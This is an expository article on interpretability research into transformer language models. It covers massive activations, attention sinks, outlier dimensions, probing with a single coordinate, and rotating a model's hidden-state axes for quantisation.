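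The values vary a little. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83. Both standard deviations are 5.5% of the average's magnitude, as would be expected if the two values grew and shrank together. If so, normalisation would cancel most of the variation, which may therefore carry little information even though 141 is huge next to ordinary values of 0.2.

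### How one coordinate changes all the others

Normalisation also explains why removing a constant can be so destructive. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the hidden state, so deleting one huge value enlarges all the others. In the earlier example of (100, 1, 1, 1), zeroing the 100 made the other three coordinates nearly sixty times bigger.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in LLaMA2-7B, whose hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. Two coordinates with values of 2,557 and −1,507 are enough to give a root mean square of about 46, so normalisation shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004. If the remaining coordinates had a root mean square of 0.5, deleting the two large values would make each of the others about 90 times bigger after normalisation.

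Because RMSNorm squares every value, −100 and 100 contribute equally to the divisor. This may partly explain why Qin and colleagues found that reversing the signs of seven critical units did far less harm than setting them to zero. It doesn't explain why shrinking those units to 0.3 of their normal size was already ruinous.

### How a spike forms and what attention does with it

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed values on at most two tokens per text in LLaMA2-7B, yet the model's predictions failed throughout the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how a few values on one token affect all later tokens.

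The process starts with the position of the first token, which can attend only to itself because no token can attend to later ones. Each attention block therefore applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text. In the early layers, these matrices turn almost any token towards one particular direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in the first position, and 99.65% of them developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks end up in a similar state because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

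An early feed-forward block then amplifies this direction. A neuron's activation is SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*), and SiLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged, so the activation is roughly (*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*) for those inputs. In the neurons responsible for the spikes, *g* and *u* point in nearly the same direction, so the activation grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. These neurons also have unusually large output weights to a few coordinates, which fits the super weights that Yu and colleagues found. The affected coordinates share almost the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

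This description of the amplifier fits Llama 2 7B better than other models. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked six models and found that SiLU leaves its input roughly unchanged only in Llama 2 7B. They propose that a single coordinate of the block's normalised input sets off the spikes. In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, whose value is about 8.8 on the first token and roughly between −1 and 1 on the others. When they fed the block random numbers, it produced spikes if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. Once the input is large enough, nearly all of the output comes from a single neuron.

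However, the first token must differ from the others in more than coordinate 894. When Mao and colleagues lowered that coordinate on the first token to values typical of other tokens, the first token still received 89% of the attention in the next layer. They had to lower the coordinate to −7.5 or below before the spikes disappeared and the share fell to about 46%.

Once a spike exists, it persists, because blocks only add to the hidden state, and the middle blocks' additions to the spike's coordinates are hundreds of times smaller than the spike itself. Normalisation then gives the next block almost the same vector for every spiking token, with a few large coordinates in fixed proportions and the rest close to zero. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this uniformity in Qwen3-4B too. After the spike appears at layer 7, the first token's hidden state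 points in nearly the same direction for inputs from quite different tasks.

This near-constant vector becomes an attention sink. An attention head scores each available token by comparing its key vector with the current token's query vector, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head therefore has to place its attention somewhere, even if no earlier token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this requirement as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. In many heads, most queries match the spiking token's key better than any other, so that token receives the attention not needed elsewhere.

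Attention to a sink adds very little to a head's output. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token in Llama-3-8B has an enormous hidden state but unusually short key and value vectors. A head produces its output by averaging value vectors, weighted by attention, so a short one adds little. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, the remaining tokens share 0.1, and their contents reach the output at a tenth of full strength. The sink thus lets the model weaken a head's output. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that in LLaMA2-7B, the sink tokens contribute nearly the same thing to every token that attends to them.

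Gu and colleagues also tested inputs made of one token repeated many times. All the copies then have the same hidden state and the same massive activations, so no copy stands out. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 92% to zero. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with attention weights that did not have to sum to one, no sinks developed.

A block near the end of the network (layer 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B) writes values of about the same size and opposite sign into the spiking coordinates. This largely cancels the huge values, so they never reach the model's final prediction directly.

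### Is losing the sink what ruins the model?

If the spikes create the sinks, removing the spikes should make attention spread out. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) fixed the three most extreme coordinates in each of three models at zero or at their median for the layer, on every token and throughout the network.

| Model | Attention to first token, before and after | Loss, before and after |
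|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |

In Llama-3-8B, the attention sink vanished, while attention from each token to itself and to the previous token hardly changed. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks but still predicted text very badly. Fixing random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. Li used only eight texts, but the effects are large.

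Losing the sink can't be the whole explanation, since two of the models failed without losing it. The change in scale that normalisation causes could account for the rest. Lost information could too, because Li altered the coordinates on every token, including the words that the model needs to understand.

### Models trained without spikes

Training a model without spikes is another way to test whether they hold anything essential. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The table shows the share of attention heads with a sink and the size of the largest activation.

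| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalising a block's output before adding it to the hidden state limits how large a value the block can write. DynamicTanh squeezes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate no longer shrinks its neighbours. Both changes removed most of the spike and left the sinks in place. In contrast, the last row shows that training the model only on predictions with a long preceding text removed most of the sinks, while the largest activation grew tenfold.

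The gate multiplies each head's output by a number computed from the current hidden state, so the model can reduce a head's output directly. With this gate, both spikes and sinks nearly disappeared. Gates whose values did not depend on the text had much less effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that spikes and sinks occur together because of common design choices, and that a model can predict text well without either.

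Gating doesn't always affect attention sinks and large activations equally. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that it reduced both in Pythia-410M, where the largest coordinate fell from 643 to 157. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment in which gating cut the largest value from 74.9 to 36.2 but barely changed the sinks.

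Earlier, Sun, Chen and colleagues had removed the spikes from a small GPT-2 by supplying the constant directly. They gave every attention head one extra key vector and one extra value vector, which the model learned during training and did not tie to any token. The altered GPT-2 performed as well as the standard one without developing massive activations.

That remedy doesn't seem to work in general. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated it in GPT-2 and found that the spikes shrank but the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the largest activation was about as big with the extra vectors (1,512) as without them (1,416).

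They had more success when they combined DynamicTanh with a method that limits the spread of the weights. The largest activation fell to 45, and average accuracy on a set of downstream tests stayed at 50.3%. The accuracy result matters because Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only perplexity, which can hide the kind of loss of ability that Owen and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

These experiments show that a model can learn about as much without spikes. They don't prove that an ordinary model's spikes store no knowledge, because a model that never had spikes might store the same knowledge elsewhere, just as BERT learned new tasks with its two outlier coordinates disabled. Replacing spikes with their averages gives better evidence on this question because it leaves the trained weights unchanged.

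Researchers also disagree about why spikes develop. According to one account, summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they help during training. Many tokens attend to the sink, so it accumulates large gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. Because normalisation divides gradients as well as values, a huge activation dampens the sink's gradients. When proponents of this account changed how gradients flow through the value vectors, massive activations shrank but the sinks persisted.

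*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that spikes can be hard to remove by changing a model's architecture. When models with 160 and 290 million parameters were given a separate, protected part of the hidden state for preparing their answers, they recreated the first-token spike inside it. The paper treats this as evidence that spikes have a function, which they could have even if they are constants.

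### Not every large value matters

The original experiment covered two closely related models. Owen and colleagues repeated it on many more, and took separate averages for the first token and later tokens. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of these models.

| Model | Unaltered | Massive activations at zero | Massive activations at average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
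| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The last column supports the original conclusion in every row, but the middle one varies widely. The last three models have massive activations but barely depend on them, so a value can be a thousand times larger than its neighbours without being essential. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would fail. Damage tended to be worse in models where the values rose abruptly in the early layers, stayed level and fell abruptly near the end, but Gemma-7B failed without following that pattern.

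Weakening a spike can even help slightly. Shi and colleagues masked the coordinates that normalisation weights most heavily in the input to attention after the spike forms. This raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's accuracy on five tests by 0.1 to 0.9 points. They suggest that a completely rigid first token limits how well attention can adapt to the text. Gains this small might not carry over to other models.

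Some coordinates have large values on many tokens, and engineers who compress language models call these outlier features. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched for them using an established definition, which requires a size above 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations.

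The two kinds are easy to confuse because papers use different terms for them. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) includes a table of equivalent terms, which shows that a "massive activation" in one paper is an "activation spike" in another and a "residual-state peak" in a third. A ranking by average size, like the one Roh and colleagues used, can pick up both kinds, because one enormous value on the first token and moderately large values on every token both raise a coordinate's average.

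A constant may also be present on every word of the text. In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, removing coordinate 3848 reduces the output to loops, and *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* likens that coordinate's consistently high value to a learned bias. A coordinate that is large on every word could therefore be a constant, a signal about the text, or a mixture of the two.

### Could one coordinate hold a constant and a meaning?

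The best reply in defence of specialisation is that Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced coordinates 1415 and 2533 on at most two tokens and left them unchanged on the rest. A coordinate could hold a constant on the first token and still vary with meaning on the words that follow, and their experiment would not reveal it.

Coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B may be a case of this. It has a huge value on the opening marker and modestly higher values on topic words than on other words. Coordinate 2106 is a better candidate for specialisation. In the question about cellular respiration that Roh and colleagues examined, its ten highest tokens are nearly all terms such as "ATP" and "respiration", with values around 40, and the opening marker isn't among them.

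But the constant in coordinate 334 could account for much of the damage on its own. Zeroing only the massive activations of Gemma-2-2B raised its perplexity from 8 to 102 (see the table above). The value of 2,048 on the opening marker is very probably one of these activations. The two results can't be compared directly, because Owen and colleagues didn't test exam questions and Roh and colleagues used a version of the model with further training.

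Replacing the coordinate with its overall average would not separate the two explanations. In a 100-token question, a coordinate that is 2,048 on the first token, 324 on the second and about 120 on the rest averages roughly 140. Using 140 everywhere would shrink the first value to a fifteenth and destroy the constant that the test was supposed to preserve. A median has the same problem, which is why Li's experiment, the closest so far, can't separate the explanations either.

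The deciding control is to treat the spiking tokens separately from the rest. One run would set the coordinate to zero on the opening marker and any other spiking tokens, and leave it unchanged on all other tokens. A second run would leave the spiking tokens unchanged and replace the coordinate on every other token with its average over those tokens, computed for each layer across questions from all subjects. The second run would remove what the coordinate conveys about the topic but preserve its constant part on every token.

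If the coordinate matters as a constant, the first run should lower accuracy in every subject and the second should barely change it. If the coordinate holds specialised information, the second run should also lower accuracy, mostly in the coordinate's own subject. For coordinate 2106, the model would then lose accuracy on biology questions but keep nearly all of its accuracy on mathematics.

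## Can a task be solved from a single dimension?

Masking a coordinate shows whether a model's performance depends on it. Researchers can also leave the model intact and measure how well one coordinate alone predicts the right answer. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) found that in some small models one coordinate does almost as well as the whole hidden state.

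### One threshold in eight small models

They fine-tuned eight models, none larger than 410 million parameters, on five language tasks with two possible answers. Examples are whether a film review is positive and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Normally, a small added classifier reads the answer from the whole of the final hidden state. Rudman and colleagues replaced it with a rule that looks only at the coordinate with the highest variance. They identified this coordinate and its average value *μ* from 500 training examples. For a text on which the coordinate has the value *x*, the rule is:

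answer = 1 if *x* > *μ* + *ε*, and 0 otherwise

They tried every *ε* from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, with the inequality in both directions, and kept the combination that got the most training examples right.

Suppose the rule uses only one of the 768 coordinates, which averages 12 on film reviews, and the best offset is *ε* = −1.5. The threshold is then 10.5, so a new review with a value of 11.3 counts as positive, even though 11.3 is below the average, and one with a value of 7.2 counts as negative.

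The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks. Losses are relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% would be a 25% loss.

| Model | Whole hidden state | Highest-variance coordinate | Relative loss | Relative loss with the best coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90% | 79.66% | 2.85% | 2.48% |
| ALBERT | 85.38% | 80.13% | 6.12% | 1.90% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06% | 74.71% | 7.48% | 5.20% |
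| Pythia-410M | 84.69% | 75.02% | 11.44% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23% | 65.84% | 12.58% | 10.27% |
| BERT | 83.58% | 69.43% | 16.33% | 1.50% |
| DistilBERT | 80.48% | 63.94% | 19.12% | 4.44% |
| RoBERTa | 88.17% | 71.21% | 19.23% | 0.43% |

Relative losses make the rule look better than it is, because a model can score well on some of these tasks without reading the text. On the paraphrase task, always giving the more common answer scores 68.38%. GPT-2 fell from 78.92% to 74.08%, which is a relative loss of 6% but nearly half of its margin above 68.38%.

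The most striking result is that Pythia-410M lost no accuracy on the question-answering task, scoring 91.41% both ways. But all of this model's scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests they come from just 128 examples. An accuracy of 91% would then have a margin of error of about five points. On two other tasks, the same model's highest-variance coordinate did worse than always giving the same answer would have.

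### Why so many coordinates hold the answer

Rudman and colleagues also applied the rule to every coordinate separately (last column of the table). The best coordinate nearly matched the whole hidden state, even in BERT and RoBERTa. On the question-answering task, BERT's performance fell by 22.66% with its highest-variance coordinate but only 0.56% with its fifth-highest. In seven cases, the best coordinate beat the full classifier. Choosing the best of hundreds of coordinates probably explains some of that, but many coordinates clearly passed the test.

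Fine-tuning would be expected to have this effect. In the simplest design, the added classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and answers according to its sign:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Training pushes *s* up for one answer and down for the other. The most direct way is to shift each coordinate in proportion to its weight, so every coordinate with a sizeable weight individually encodes the answer.

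The same process raises the variance. Suppose a coordinate is *m* + *a* for one answer and *m* − *a* for the other, the two answers are equally common, and random noise adds a variance of 1, giving a total variance of *a*² + 1. If *a* is 2, the variance is 5, and a threshold at *m* classifies 98% of texts correctly. If *a* is 0.2, the variance is 1.04, and the threshold classifies 58% correctly. Fine-tuning therefore produces high variance and a readable answer in the same coordinate, whatever that coordinate did before.

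BERT fits this account well. Before fine-tuning, it had two outliers, meaning coordinates with a variance at least five times the average. Afterwards, Rudman and colleagues counted 62 across all tasks and training runs. In GPT-2 the number rose only from six to eight, and the same three coordinates had the largest variances, but the largest variance rose from 619 to 3,512. Fine-tuning seems to have created new outliers in BERT and reused existing ones in GPT-2. It doesn't always raise the largest variance, which fell in two of the three Pythia models.

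Rudman and colleagues applied the threshold only after fine-tuning, and only to the last layer. By then the model has processed the text using all its coordinates. A single number can hold the final answer even if computing it required the whole network.

### Two dimensions of a larger model

Tests on larger models nearly reproduce this result. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) studied embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for searching and sorting instead of continuing the text. One of them, gte-Qwen2, has 7.6 billion parameters and produces vectors with 3,584 dimensions. The researchers kept only the first few dimensions and trained a simple classifier on them.

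With two dimensions, gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.34 on five classification tasks, most of them about the sentiment of reviews. The much smaller E5-large averaged 75.69 with all 1,024 dimensions. With eight dimensions, gte-Qwen2 did almost as well as with all 3,584.

Some embedding models owe such results to *Matryoshka* training, which makes the first few dimensions useful by themselves. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) lists Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding among the models trained this way. To rule out this explanation, Tsukagoshi and Sasano also kept random dimensions instead of the first ones, and the results were much the same. Information about the label is therefore not confined to a few special dimensions.

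Search was harder than classification. Its scores fell steadily as the researchers removed dimensions, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points with 512 left. A search engine has to tell each document from all the others, whereas a classifier only needs to extract a single label from the vector. The prompt also matters because it specifies which kind of task the vector is for. Tsukagoshi and Sasano gave gte-Qwen2 the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different prompts and estimated how many dimensions the vectors really varied in. The estimate was about 22 with classification prompts and 32 with prompts for search queries. Asking for a label seems to make the model discard some of the other differences between texts.

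One unit does less well in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. The test picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, and trains a classifier on that feature alone. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, for Gemma-2-2B, one feature gave an accuracy of about 76.5% over 113 tasks and five gave 81.0%.

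Each of those features is a direction that mixes many coordinates. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) also tested the model's raw coordinates, and the learned features did better. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a single direction distinguished reasoning questions from factual ones as well as a probe using all 1,024 dimensions. That comparison used only 400 examples, and the paper limits its claim to them.

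### Dropping half the dimensions

If many coordinates of a model's output vector carry the same information, the vector should still work well after many of them are removed. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed a random half of the dimensions from the vectors of six embedding models. The models kept 95% to 98% of their performance on 12 classification tasks, and 87% to nearly 100% on 14 search tasks.

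Part of the reason is that a search engine compares two vectors by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. If no small group of products dominates the sum, a random half of them adds up to roughly half the total, so the ranking of documents hardly changes.

Takeshita and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that a random half of the dimensions would include harmful ones as well as useful ones. When they removed dimensions one at a time, many removals improved the score. In E5-large, this was true of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions on the classification tasks. But removing any one of them changed the average score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If most dimensions made no real difference, chance alone would make many removals slightly raise the score and many others slightly lower it.

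In five of the six models, removing the outlier dimensions had no more effect than removing the same number of other dimensions. The sixth, E5-Mistral, scored higher on search without its 32 outliers (0.651) than without 32 other dimensions (0.626). These findings do not contradict the masking results, because Takeshita and colleagues removed dimensions only from the model's final vector. Every layer had already used the outliers for normalisation and attention, so removing them could not disrupt the network's computation.

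They also tested two models that generate text, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They removed the first or last half of the final hidden state, just before the model converts it into scores for the next token.

| Model | Final hidden state | Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Complete | 68.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First half removed | 58.0% | 0.9% |
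| Llama 3.1 8B | Last half removed | 58.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Complete | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | First half removed | 70.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Last half removed | 70.9% | 1.1% |

(The exam figures need some caution, because the paper's appendix gives exactly the same numbers for a different test.)

Mathematics scores may fall further because the answers are longer than a single letter, as with the twelve neurons that He and colleagues masked. If a solution has 150 tokens and the model gets each one acceptably right 97% of the time, only about 1% of solutions contain no mistake. The collapse in mathematics therefore doesn't show that mathematical knowledge uses more dimensions than exam knowledge.

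### Does the model use what we can read?

Rudman and colleagues state in their abstract that the value in a single outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". Their experiment can't establish this, because they read the value without changing it.

A classifier could add up 100 coordinates, each contributing +0.1 for yes and −0.1 for no. An experimenter could then read the answer from any one coordinate, but reversing that coordinate on a "yes" text would lower the total only from 10 to 9.8, and the classifier would still answer yes. To test the claim, Rudman and colleagues would have to move the highest-variance coordinate across the threshold, leave the others unchanged, and count how often the model's answer changes. It might change often in GPT-2, where that coordinate is very large.

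Information can also be readable from a model's hidden states without affecting its answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 logical conclusions were valid. It answered yes every time, although half were invalid. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. In the model's output, yes always scored higher than no, but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions, so shifting the decision threshold by a constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

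### Dimensions that dominate similarity but not predictions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, had argued two years before Rudman and colleagues that the most conspicuous dimensions matter little to a model's behaviour. They started from cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

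A single very large coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, but removing the first coordinate reduces it to zero. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity between random pairs of words. Large coordinates also determined which pairs were rated as similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

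They then set each coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, removing the coordinates that dominated similarity made almost no difference to the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. Many of the dominant coordinates responded to full stops or to the first position in the text.

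Rudman and colleagues present their result as a challenge to this view, but both can be right. Timkey and van Schijndel studied models trained only to predict words, and fine-tuning could later have encoded the answer in the same coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel's ablation also differs from the one by Kovaleva and colleagues, who disabled BERT's outliers in every layer. If early layers need a large constant for attention, removing it only near the end of the model would make it look unimportant.

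### A constant push towards common words

Word frequency may also explain what outlier dimensions do. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) re-examined BERT's coordinates 308 and 381. In some layers, the size of both coordinates rose with the current token's frequency in the training data, far more than the size of random coordinates did. For 381, this link was strongest in the middle layers, where disabling the coordinate also did the most harm. For 308, the link was strong in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate did the most harm in the late ones, so frequency can't be all that 308 encodes.

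Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers of this kind in a protein model and an audio model, and suggest that their vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens may be the reason. However, an image model did have two, which word frequency can't explain, and disabling both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, tested the idea on eight larger models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words. They counted a last-layer coordinate as an outlier if its median size was among the largest 1% of all values. This definition selects coordinates that are extreme on most texts, whereas Rudman and colleagues selected those that vary most.

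Macocco and colleagues then set either the outliers or everything else in the last layer to zero.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Accuracy, only outliers kept | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
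| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outliers made the predictions less accurate but more varied. With only its 36 outliers left, Pythia-12B predicted just 195 different tokens, and "the" was by far the most common. It was still right 4.7% of the time, because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

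A token's final score is a sum over coordinates, so Macocco and colleagues could measure how much the outliers contribute to it. When Pythia-12B correctly predicts a rarer word such as "States", its outliers still add about 5 to the score of "the", as much as when the model predicts "the". A lead of 5 alone would make one token about 150 times as probable as another. The rarer word scores higher only because the other 5,084 coordinates outweigh the outliers. The outliers consistently favour common words, while the other coordinates adapt the prediction to the text.

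This account fits five of the eight models. In two of the exceptions, OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions roughly cancel out. The third, StableLM-12B, became much less accurate without its outliers, but its predictions became less varied, and its outliers favoured no particular token.

BERT also seems to contradict the account, because it predicted common words more often when Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outliers. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier. The choice of layers could matter as well. Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers in every layer, which disrupts attention throughout the model. Removing Llama-7B's super weight also made it favour common words, so overusing "the" may be a general effect of severe damage to a model. Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer, so their result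 is better evidence of what the outliers contribute to the prediction.

Most of these last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so they are largely different from the massive activations that produce attention sinks. Roh and colleagues, who assign subjects such as biology to individual coordinates, zeroed each coordinate in every layer, including the last. Some of the damage they measured could therefore come from the model losing its tendency to predict common words, which it needs in every subject.

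## Does the answer depend on the choice of axes?

Most of the experiments so far switched off coordinates of the hidden state, but a vector's coordinates depend on the axes used to describe it. Suppose a town lies 3 km east and 4 km north of a station. If we turn the map's grid until one axis points at the town, its coordinates become 5 and 0. The town hasn't moved, but neither coordinate now gives its distance north. An engineer can turn the axes of a transformer's hidden state in the same way without changing the model's answers.

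### Turning the axes of a model

A rotation multiplies a vector by a matrix *Q* that preserves all lengths and angles. To rotate a model, the engineer multiplies every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state by *Q*, so that each block writes a rotated vector. She multiplies every matrix that reads the hidden state by the inverse of *Q*, written *Q*ᵀ. If *W* is one of these reading matrices and *x* is its usual input, the two changes cancel:

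(*W* *Q*ᵀ)(*Q* *x*) = *W* *x*

The normalisation step, RMSNorm, divides the hidden state by its length, which a rotation preserves, so it scales the rotated state by the same factor. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the rotated model computes exactly the same outputs as the original.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, but the engineer can build these factors into the next weight matrix before rotating. LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). SliceGPT avoids this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

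A rotation can spread the spike in the earlier example, (100, 1, 1, 1), across all four coordinates so that none stands out. A Hadamard matrix is a rotation whose entries all have the same size. In four dimensions, each new coordinate is half the sum of the old ones, with a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs. The first is (100 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 51.5. The other three are (100 − 1 + 1 − 1)/2, (100 + 1 − 1 − 1)/2 and (100 − 1 − 1 + 1)/2, which all equal 49.5. The vector's length is still 100.01.

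| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (100, 1, 1, 1) | (51.5, 49.5, 49.5, 49.5) |
| First coordinate masked | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 49.5, 49.5, 49.5) |
| Masked state, described in the original axes | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (74.25, −24.75, −24.75, −24.75) |

Masking one coordinate of the rotated state leaves three quarters of the spike when there are four coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the same kind of rotation turns a spike of 2,557 into a value of about 40 or −40 in every coordinate, so masking one reduces the spike by less than 1.

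Roh and colleagues found a coordinate in Qwen-3-8B that, when masked, cut exam accuracy from 73% to 22%. A rotated copy of the model would answer every question identically, but it would probably have no such coordinate, because the direction responsible would no longer line up with one. Removing that direction from the copy would still do just as much damage.

### Rotated models in practice

Engineers rotate real models to make them easier to quantise, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, and the largest number in a vector usually determines the spacing between them. If the largest number is 100, the values are about 14 apart, so a 1 rounds to zero.

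*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated Llama-2 models with large Hadamard matrices, which removed the outliers from the hidden state, and then quantised the models. With 8 bits per number, the rotated 7B model had a perplexity of 5.50, compared with 5.47 for the original. With 4 bits, its perplexity was 6.10, compared with 14.26 and 83.12 for two earlier methods that kept the original axes.

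Later methods search for better rotations. The ideal vector for quantisation has coordinates that are all the same size, and *ConQuR* (Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri, 2026) adjusts the rotation to bring hidden states as close to this as possible. Llama-3-70B had an average perplexity of 6.19 on three collections of text. Quantising its weights and activations to 4 bits raised this to 13.26 with QuaRot's fixed rotation and 8.25 with ConQuR's. The choice of axes doesn't change the original calculation, so this large gap comes from rounding errors. *KurTail* (Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2025) also improved on QuaRot by learning a rotation that makes extreme values rarer.

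SliceGPT rotates the axes to line up with the directions in which the hidden state varies most, then deletes the axes along which it varies least. Llama-2-70B kept 99% of its test performance after losing a quarter of its parameters this way.

### Why trained models still have special axes

Trained models have outliers in a few coordinates, whereas a large signal should be spread over many if the axes are arbitrary. A model has a privileged basis if its axes differ systematically from other directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of the outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 hidden coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had magnitudes above 6.

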